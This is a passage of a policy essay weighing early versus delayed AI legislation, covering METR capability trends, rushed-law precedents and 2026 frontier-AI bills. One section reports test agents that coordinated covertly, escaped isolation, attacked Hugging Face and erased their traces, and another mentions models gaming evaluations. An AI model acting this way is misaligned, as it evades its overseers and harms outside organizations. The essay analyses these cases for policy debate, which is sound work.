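Five governments are far too few for a statistical comparison, and they differ in more than timing. The EU has to coordinate 27 national governments, China has no free elections, and New York City relies on a small agency that has many other laws to enforce. If British AI companies do better than French ones over the next ten years, the reason could easily be differences in investment or universities.

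In its strong version, the claim about early laws is that they miss their target because nobody can foresee the technology, and then persist because nobody can remove them. Even a few cases can disprove a claim that general. The EU's first draft fits the first part well, but New York's law does not, since the technology it covered did not change and the city failed to enforce the law. The second part has less support. The EU amended its Act within two years, Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, and China supplemented its rules within months. So far, early AI rules have been easier to delay or weaken than advocates of waiting predict.

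Rules may become harder to revise once companies have paid to comply with them, especially if the cost keeps out competitors, and most of these revisions came before the duties applied to anyone. China's 2022 rules and New York's law have both stayed in force for several years, though New York's may have lasted only because it burdens very few employers.

The comparison provides even less evidence about whether early rules do any good. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems have not started, Colorado's original duties never took effect, and too few New York employers published audits to show whether auditing reduces bias. Britain has not had a catastrophe while waiting, but no other country has had one either, so this is weak evidence for its policy. A fair test of the AI Act's rules for hiring software will not be possible until at least 2028, about seven years after the Commission proposed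 them.

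## Whether there would be time to legislate after general AI arrives

Premise 5 of the argument for waiting is that once general AI exists, legislatures will act in much less time than the seven-year wait for a verdict on rules about hiring software. For that to be true, people would have to recognize that general AI had arrived, and lawmakers would have to pass a law before the technology changed again and before companies and customers depended on the systems too heavily to change course.

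### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about dangerous AI for more than twenty years, doubts that people would recognize general AI when it arrives. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students worked on a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when they began to cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

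Yudkowsky thinks people in a group can ignore smoke because nobody wants to panic over nothing, so everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others react. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He thinks AGI will never have an equivalent, because although there may be many signs that it is close, they are "always going to be arguable."

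One reason he gives is that even the people closest to an invention misjudge whether or when it will work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Everyone else knew less than they did. Another reason is that people explain achievements away, sometimes correctly. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that chess takes less general intelligence than they had thought.

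Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered, and one of their answers was unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything.

Yudkowsky was writing for researchers who were deciding when to start work on safety, and his argument is weaker when applied to legislators. They often act without knowing when something will happen. For example, they insure bank deposits without knowing when the next bank run will come. One reader of his essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms largely because schools drill them to. An arbitrary signal might therefore work for AI if people agreed beforehand on the signal and how to respond to it. Although this is a good reply to Yudkowsky, it is a weak argument for waiting, because people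 would have to reach that agreement early.

His point about inside knowledge has held up well. In the fall of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping competitors. Members of Congress could read the conclusions but not most of the best evidence for them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main conclusion, which was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

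### How many doublings fit into a law

METR also produces the most widely cited measure of how fast AI is improving. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long the professionals take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how difficult those tasks are, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in much less than ten hours.

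In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The EU's AI Act took 39 months to get from proposal to entry into force. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI models can do would double about eleven times in that period. If models could do one-hour tasks when the Commission published its draft, they would be able to do tasks of about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, by the time the law entered into force. California's SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models, took about nine months from introduction to signature, enough time for two or three doublings, or an increase from one hour to nearly six. But California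 had a head start because its legislature had already debated the vetoed SB 1047. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, the process took about 20 months, or between five and six doublings.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes, among other things, that the current rate continues. The rate was much slower for most of the time the AI Act was under negotiation. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about seven months per doubling for 2019 to 2025, and at that rate there would be five or six doublings in the same 39 months. The rate could also rise again if AI speeds up AI research. Tom Davidson, who studies that possibility, thinks METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the full automation of AI research is much closer. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power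 for experiments might slow it.

It also treats every doubling as an equal step, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling rate itself seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3.

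The most serious assumption is that these tasks represent the work people care about. Most are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity that a computer can mark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day of work, since the professional knows the project and has to deal with other people. METR's November update added tasks that need more judgment, and the models did worse on them. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

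*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. The extrapolated length of task that a model completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If that gap stayed constant, it would give lawmakers about another year and a half at the current doubling rate, which is helpful but not long. Naam says the gap is growing, and if he is right, lawmakers have considerably more time than the doublings suggest.

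A steady average can also hide sudden jumps in particular skills, and those jumps may matter more to a regulator. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of the FrontierMath problems, which the mathematician Terence Tao expected to "resist AIs for several years at least." Earlier models had solved 2% of them, and then OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25%.

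Incident reporting and the other measures that Leicht favors would make sense at any time horizon, regardless of the number of doublings. The comparison is most worrying for laws that must describe what the systems can do, and for dangers that appear at a capability level a model could reach while a bill is in committee.

### When everyone already depends on it

Late laws may also achieve less. Kolt and colleagues compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing a border helps most early, when officials know least, and very little once the disease is everywhere. They conclude that the case for strong intervention can get weaker as the evidence gets better. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma in which the harm also spreads by itself.

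Waiting could also make regulation politically harder. By the time general AI is obvious to everyone, hospitals, banks and government agencies will probably have built their work around it, and the companies selling it will be extremely rich. Anthropic has already sold shares to the public, so ordinary savers and pension funds could lose money if a law hurts its profits. A government that relies on a system for defense or tax collection might also be reluctant to suspend it.

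Governments can still regulate an entrenched industry, but it is harder. They regulated cigarettes long after smoking had become part of daily life, though it took decades and many people died in the meantime. An industry's size can also turn voters against it. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future* describes the November 2026 midterms as exposing "a growing disenchantment with Silicon Valley's vision of the future." A party that thinks it can win votes by regulating an industry has a reason to try, though public opinion does not determine whether Congress can still control that industry.

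### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best reply to these arguments is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change the world enormously but over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They call such technologies "normal," in contrast to the view of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

They distinguish four stages that other people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as an editor that writes computer code. People and organizations adopt the products, and finally they reorganize their work to make good use of them. Researchers can invent methods very quickly without the last stage speeding up much. Factories had electric motors for decades before productivity rose noticeably, because owners first had to redesign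 the buildings and retrain the workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the adoption of AI to lag decades behind its capabilities in medicine and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Hospitals, insurers, courts and existing safety rules slow adoption down. Narayanan and Kapoor also think benchmark scores are a poor guide to economic effects, since a model that passes the bar exam still cannot do most of a lawyer's job. Kapoor said he was not surprised when the models METR tested did badly on open-ended tasks.

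If the theory that AI is a normal technology is right, legislatures need to keep up with AI's effects on patients, workers and borrowers rather than with new models in the laboratory. Those effects would arrive slowly enough for legislatures to see them and respond. A sudden jump to AGI would not change this much, because customers would still take time to trust even a brilliant system. One disappointing model does not confirm the theory, however. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns readers who were drawn to the theory by disappointment with GPT-5 that they may have misunderstood it.

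The theory works well for most harms that depend on adoption, including mass unemployment and bad medical decisions, but much less well for harms that don't. Someone who wants to attack a power grid does not need the grid's owner to reorganize anything, and a company can use its models in its own laboratory on the day it trains them. AI companies are probably the world's quickest adopters of AI, and they have the most capable systems.

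Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It adds that many of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be right, but for different reasons.

The theory is also of limited use to people who oppose all new rules. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that it does not extend to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Someone could accept the theory and still support passing a law on hiring software now.

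### Laws written in a hurry

Legislatures can also act very quickly when they are frightened. Each of these American laws followed a disaster, and the last column shows how many doublings, at METR's current rate, would fit into the time the law took.

| Law | Event | Time from event to signature | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act (2020) | National emergency over COVID-19 | 2 weeks | Less than 1 |
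| USA PATRIOT Act (2001) | September 11 attacks | 6 weeks | Less than 1 |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act (2002) | Bankruptcy of Enron | 8 months | About 2 |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (1938) | Deaths from a poisonous medicine | 8 months | About 2 |
| Dodd–Frank Act (2010) | Bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers | 22 months | About 6 |

The two quickest laws mainly authorized spending or gave more power to existing agencies. The laws that regulated an industry's conduct took eight months or more, and an AI law would probably be of this kind. Carrying out a law can also take years after it is signed. Five years after Dodd–Frank, regulators had still not finished about a third of the rules it required, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

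When laws are written this quickly, legislators tend to vote on text they have barely read, and the text often gives officials broad powers in vague words. One section of the PATRIOT Act let investigators demand "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism inquiry. The National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which the public learned only in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized this. Congress had given the section an expiration date but kept extending it, and the section did not lapse until 2020.

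Hasty laws also tend to target the last disaster. In 1991, after several savage dog attacks, Britain took a few months to ban pit bulls and three other types. The law classifies dogs by appearance, not behaviour, so the police have had to argue in court about the shape of dogs' heads, and many dangerous dogs were never covered. An AI law written in the month after a disaster could easily ban the kind of model involved and fail to cover the next kind.

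But some of these laws were good. The 1938 drug law, which made companies show that a medicine was safe before selling it, is still the basis of American drug regulation. Congress passed it after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children, in the fall of 1937. Congress could respond with a decent law because it already had a bill, which had been stalled since 1933. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for people who want to wait, as long as somebody writes the bill in the meantime.

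A president can move faster than Congress, but a later president can undo those actions. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI.

### The break-in and what followed

Events in 2026 tested the premise, at least in part. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which each AI agent was supposed to be isolated. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* (Carson, 2026) recounts that the agents found a way to communicate and, from May to July, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorized. In July, hundreds of them got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face over several days. They also tried to erase their traces so that OpenAI's engineers would not find out.

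METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and they seem to have done it mainly to learn how the test was scored. By October, agents run by Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on other organizations' systems, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026).

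OpenAI announced the AGI era on September 3. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up. He cited the break-in as one reason. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed. Both said they would give independent evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. Carson, who wants reporting and audits to be compulsory, called this progress but asked why it should depend on the companies' goodwill.

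Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread*, calls the warnings misdirection because the executives talk as if they were watching a danger that someone else should prevent. He has a point, since Amodei and Altman run two of the companies creating that danger. But an executive in a race, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, can sincerely want a rule that applies to everyone and still not be the first to stop.

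Leaders in Washington mostly opposed intervening. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said, "We do not want to jump in." President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins." He said "we can put guardrails," but rejected a slowdown and blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. That same week, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, jointly urged the government to slow the race. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, thought this was perhaps the strangest sight of the week.

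Public opinion was closer to the views of Bannon and Sanders. In five differently worded national polls from 2026, collected by Hendrix, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

Democrats won the House in November, but Congress had still not passed the FRONTIER Act by the end of the month. Illinois enacted a law on frontier models in July, though its legislature had passed the bill before the break-in became public. The quickest legal response came under existing law, when Iowa included OpenAI's testing of agents in its October lawsuit.

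### Whether this was the arrival

These events can be read as evidence that the arrival of general AI does not lead to legislation. A leading company said AGI had arrived, its agents had broken into another company, the heads of two leading developers asked for a slower pace, and most of the public agreed with them. If a legislature does nothing after all that, there is little reason to rely on it to act in time later.

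The other reading is that AGI had not arrived. Altman himself did not find the term very useful that September, the models METR evaluated still failed at tasks requiring judgment, and nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face. On this view, Congress responded appropriately to a serious security incident and would act differently after an unmistakable crisis, as it did in 2001 and 2020.

The second reading is reasonable, but Yudkowsky predicted that people would say it. The next system will also have some task it can't do and some definition it doesn't meet. He wrote that anyone who proposes doing nothing yet should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when. A legislator who thinks September 2026 was too early could make that claim testable by naming an event that would be late enough.

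Yudkowsky's explanation for inaction fits 2026 less well. He expected people to keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but by September senators, chief executives and most poll respondents were saying that AI worried them. Trump also took AI seriously, saying it was so important that the United States had to win, which is premise 4 of the argument for waiting. On that premise, as on McGinnis's version of it, clearer signs that general AI had arrived might make some politicians less willing to legislate.

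It is also too soon to call Congress slow by its own standards. Sarbanes–Oxley took eight months, and eight months from the disclosure of the break-in would be March 2027. If the trend continues, METR's time horizon will have doubled about twice between the disclosure and then. The new House will have been sitting since January, but any bill it passes will also have to pass the Senate, and then get either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

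## Laws that cover only the most capable systems

A legislature that might be too slow after general AI arrives could act before it does. Some people want this and would leave narrow AI almost entirely alone, which turns the argument for waiting round. Like many who want to wait, they think loan-scoring programs need few new rules, but they would regulate the most general systems first instead of last. Their argument has three premises:

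1. The gravest danger comes from systems that are both general and autonomous.
2. Narrow tools can deliver most of the benefits people want from AI.
3. Prevention has to come before the dangerous capability exists.

Premise 1 alone justifies watching general systems closely. A ban on building them is justified only if all three premises hold, because a ban gives up benefits and has to start early.

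### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* gives the fullest version of this argument. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" because he thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess engine plays brilliantly but is neither autonomous nor general. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on roads. The chatbots of 2023 could discuss almost anything but acted only when prompted. A system strong in all three qualities could pursue a goal for weeks, get around obstacles its makers had not foreseen, and replace people instead of helping them. Aguirre doubts that anyone could reliably control such a system.

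His proposed rules get stricter as a system combines more of the three. A system strong in only one would face light requirements that depended on its use. For a system strong in all three, the makers would need government approval of a safety plan before training began, and they would be liable for harm even if they had been careful. Nobody could train a model using more than 10^27 operations until countries agreed to lift the cap.

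Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, published his call for a ban in *Time* on September 23, 2026, the day two members of Congress introduced a bill to impose one. He asks governments not to wait for "another" warning shot, which implies that they have already had one. The bill's sponsors had made a similar point three weeks earlier by citing the attack on Hugging Face when they announced their plan, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

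Some supporters of a ban would lift it under certain conditions. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the statement in a March draft of a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers. The bill fit the statement poorly, because the same data center can run either a frontier model or a hospital's scan-reading software.

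### How well the premises hold

The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for premise 1. The agents organized it themselves, which no protein model could have done. If the worry is that people will lose control of a machine, generality and autonomy are plausibly the main sources of that risk.

The premise is weaker when the concern is deliberate misuse. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues describe an experiment with a program their small company used to look for medicines. The program normally penalized toxicity, but they changed it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be deadlier. Nobody made any of them, and making them would have been much harder than listing them. Still, the program was neither general nor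 autonomous, so Aguirre's scheme would put it near the bottom.

Autonomy is also easy to add. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent by writing software that feeds its answers back to it and lets it use a computer. A law that covered only systems sold as autonomous would therefore miss models that a customer could make autonomous in an afternoon.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an excellent example for Premise 2. It can't write text, but two of its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. However, many of the recent gains in software and mathematics came from general models such as GPT-6 Astra. Companies also build some narrow products, such as the hiring filter, on general models, so stopping work on general models might slow the development of those products.

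Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI's benefits depends on generality. That share matters a lot to Bostrom's argument that delay would lead to more deaths. If narrow medical tools could find most of the cures he hopes for, postponing superintelligence would do much less harm than he suggests. A ban could also leave in place the general models people already use, so the public would give up only what more capable ones could have added. Premise 2 is more plausible if the ban allows those models, but the world it describes would then still have a great deal of general-purpose AI.

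The case for premise 3 is that testing before release comes too late. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives several reasons. Users got past ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch. Further training, sometimes for as little as $200, can remove a model's safety mechanisms, so a model that passed its tests may not stay safe. A sufficiently capable model might recognize that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Someone could also steal a dangerous model that its developer had decided not to release.

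These examples mostly concern older chatbots, and several support better security or repeated testing more than they support a ban. CFG also mentions the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, as a warning about companies cutting corners in a race. That car was a narrow system with a lot of autonomy, so the example gives little support to premise 1.

The events of 2026 fit both sides. OpenAI limited access to Astra's hacking ability after creating it, but its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Preventing a capability from existing also requires predicting which training run will produce it. Nobody can do that reliably, so a law based on premise 3 would have to stop some harmless runs.

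### From publishing plans to blocking releases

Most American laws and bills on frontier AI require much less than Aguirre calls for. California's SB 1047 of 2024, which set the pattern, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

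Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but the law doesn't let the state stop a release.

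SB 53 defines an incident fairly narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or hurts someone. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified only under a separate clause, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers above the same revenue line. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, reports that they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors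 can discover that a company has ignored its own safety framework, which readers usually can't tell from the published document.

The federal FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July 2026, combines these duties and adds a federal official to enforce them. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. Large developers would publish a framework that includes how they protect a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief would need to copy) and how they decide whether to release the model. Only the very largest would need licensed auditors. State attorneys general could ask to receive the incident reports. The bill's power to suspend a model goes beyond all three state laws. Trahan's November outline mainly changed which state laws the bill would override.

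Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger power, which would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the draft by Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The draft would also impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should test the models.

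All of these measures would still let companies build the systems. Even the Senate draft, as reported, would apply at release, when the capability exists. The measures rely on premise 1 and hardly at all on premise 3. A legislature has to describe a system in advance to forbid it before anyone has built it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

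In their summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means dissolving the business. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Because the penalties are so severe, the definition has to tell people clearly what they may not build.

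According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the Sanders bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The bill's summary, released about three weeks before the text, was broader. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. Matching people across a broad range is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. The sponsors announced the bill on September 3, the same day OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. By his account, then, OpenAI had just released a system that the bill, as summarized, might have banned. The text set a higher threshold, beating people at most things, which is closer to what researchers mean by superintelligence.

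The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic," which it defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first of the six traits listed, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include being able to hack into computers, deceive people, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or modify its own functions.

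An earlier Senate bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 and reproduced on congress.wiki, had a much narrower scope. It would have set up a federal testing program to give Congress evidence before it wrote other rules. It called a system superintelligent only if it could work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that might escape human control. This is close to Aguirre's idea that danger lies where several qualities combine, whereas Sanders and Casar require only one.

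### Three systems under the bill

The table applies the bill to a chess engine, GPT-6 Astra and an imaginary research system whose only job is to design and train better AI models. The last row uses the threshold in the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations.

| Provision | Chess engine | GPT-6 Astra | Research system |
|---|---|---|---|
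| Beats people in most domains or tasks | No | Depends on which people and which tasks | No |
| Can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | No | No evidence that it can | Probably not by itself |
| Has a precursor trait | Almost certainly not | Yes, if the sponsors are right about current models | Yes |
| Falls under the pause | No | Almost certainly | Only if its training was large enough |

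A sensible law on superintelligence should clearly exclude a chess engine. Even so, judges would need common sense to apply the list of traits to game programs. Some of these programs learn by playing themselves millions of times and adjusting their own settings, which could count as modifying their own functions if the law is read very literally. Programs that play poker well have to bluff, which is a way of deceiving people.

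In the first part of the definition, as Stan reports the bill's wording, "human" could mean an average adult or the best specialists. Astra probably beats an average adult at most written tests, but it does not beat the best specialist in every field. The ban may already cover products on sale if "human" means an average adult, but it might not apply for years if the word means the best specialists. "Domains or tasks" is also unclear, because a model could win at most individual tasks and still lose in most domains if the tasks cluster in a few fields, such as programming. The bill could send engineers to prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

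The second part has nearly the opposite problem. Everyone can agree that nobody should build a machine able to destroy humanity, but no laboratory can test for that ability directly. Inspectors would have to test for component abilities, such as hacking or evading shutdown, and argue about whether together they amount to the ability to destroy humanity. The sponsors' summary also counts "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowering humanity. "Undermining" could cover a propaganda campaign, which is harmful but far less serious than extinction.

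The precursor traits fill some of these gaps, since inspectors can test for several of them, but they also cause the bill's worst problem. In September the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason argues that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would therefore outlaw current frontier systems. A defender could answer that "automate" means taking over the whole process of AI research, which current models may not yet do. That is a fair reading of the research trait, but it doesn't answer the objection about the hacking trait.

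Sanders and Casar seem to have wanted something less drastic. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. According to the summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which makes sense only if developers may keep the rest of the model. A clause giving developers time to remove the listed traits from existing systems would fit those aims better than a ban on possessing those systems.

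But deleting the list of precursor traits would also be a mistake. The research system has one narrow skill, so it does not meet the first part of the definition, and it may be harmless itself but lead to a dangerous successor. Many people who fear superintelligence expect it to come from a system like this. Without the list, the bill would allow the system most likely to produce what it bans. Aguirre's scheme has a similar gap, since a narrow research system has only two of his three qualities, though his cap on computation would stop it from training a very large successor.

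Casar has since called for a smaller law. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and said that some Republicans might support it. The bill would ban an activity instead of a level of intelligence, so nobody would have to compare a machine with "human cognitive performance." But the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, Reason points out. A definition would have to distinguish a model that runs the research from one that helps an engineer fix a bug, which is already common at AI companies.

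### Small models and biological tools

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to regulating models by size. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote, and a law that left them out could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in risky settings or made important decisions.

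Events soon supported the objection to regulating by size. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that did about as well as leading American ones on many tests. Training it took roughly a thirtieth of the computation set as SB 1047's threshold. Supporters of frontier laws can reply that the largest models usually gain new abilities first, so testing them gives some warning before smaller models catch up. Newsom later signed SB 53, which uses the same computation threshold, so he evidently came to accept size as a way to choose which companies must report, though not necessarily which must guarantee safety. In September 2026 he also ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

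That reply fails for biological design tools, which do not trail the big language models. ESM3, the protein model that the EU's rules seem to miss, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Those viruses cannot infect people and may help treat infections that resist antibiotics. The same skill would be alarming if applied to a human virus, and it does not require general intelligence.

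President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with this by setting a second threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences: 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. ESM3 would have exceeded the lower threshold. The Sanders-Casar bill might also cover such a model, through the trait about weapons design. Legislators can therefore meet the objection quite easily, but only by giving up the promise to leave narrow AI alone. The law would then cover the most dangerous systems, most of which happen to be general.

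### Whether a ban would move the work abroad

Concern about foreign rivals is a weak objection to SB 53 or the audits in the FRONTIER Act, because a company gains almost nothing by moving a laboratory to avoid writing a report. It is a serious objection to a ban on development, which could give Chinese laboratories the lead without making anyone safer. Roll Call reports that some people, including in the tech industry, have opposed a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry is allowed to set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. His reply answers people who prefer voluntary promises, but it doesn't address the possibility that China would continue development during a pause.

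To keep other countries from building superintelligence, the bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban it, and the sponsors' summary adds export controls. Aguirre has argued that such controls could work because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. He also thinks the race itself is a mistake, because a country that builds a machine it can't control hasn't won anything. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. A British bill, however, would do little to reassure people worried about China.

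People who share the sponsors' fears disagree about what to do first. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach." He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. Others want to act now. Fortune reports that a few employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself.

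If Trump is right that the United States is well ahead of China, a short pause would use up only part of that lead, but a permanent ban would eventually use up all of it. The objection is therefore much stronger against the bill's permanent ban than against its temporary pause, and the ban probably needs a treaty to work.

### What a frontier law leaves out

None of these measures would have helped the patients passed over because of the biased health score, because that program was small and narrow and its makers would have had no duties under SB 53 or Aguirre's cap. People who care mainly about such harms can reasonably complain that a frontier law doesn't address them.

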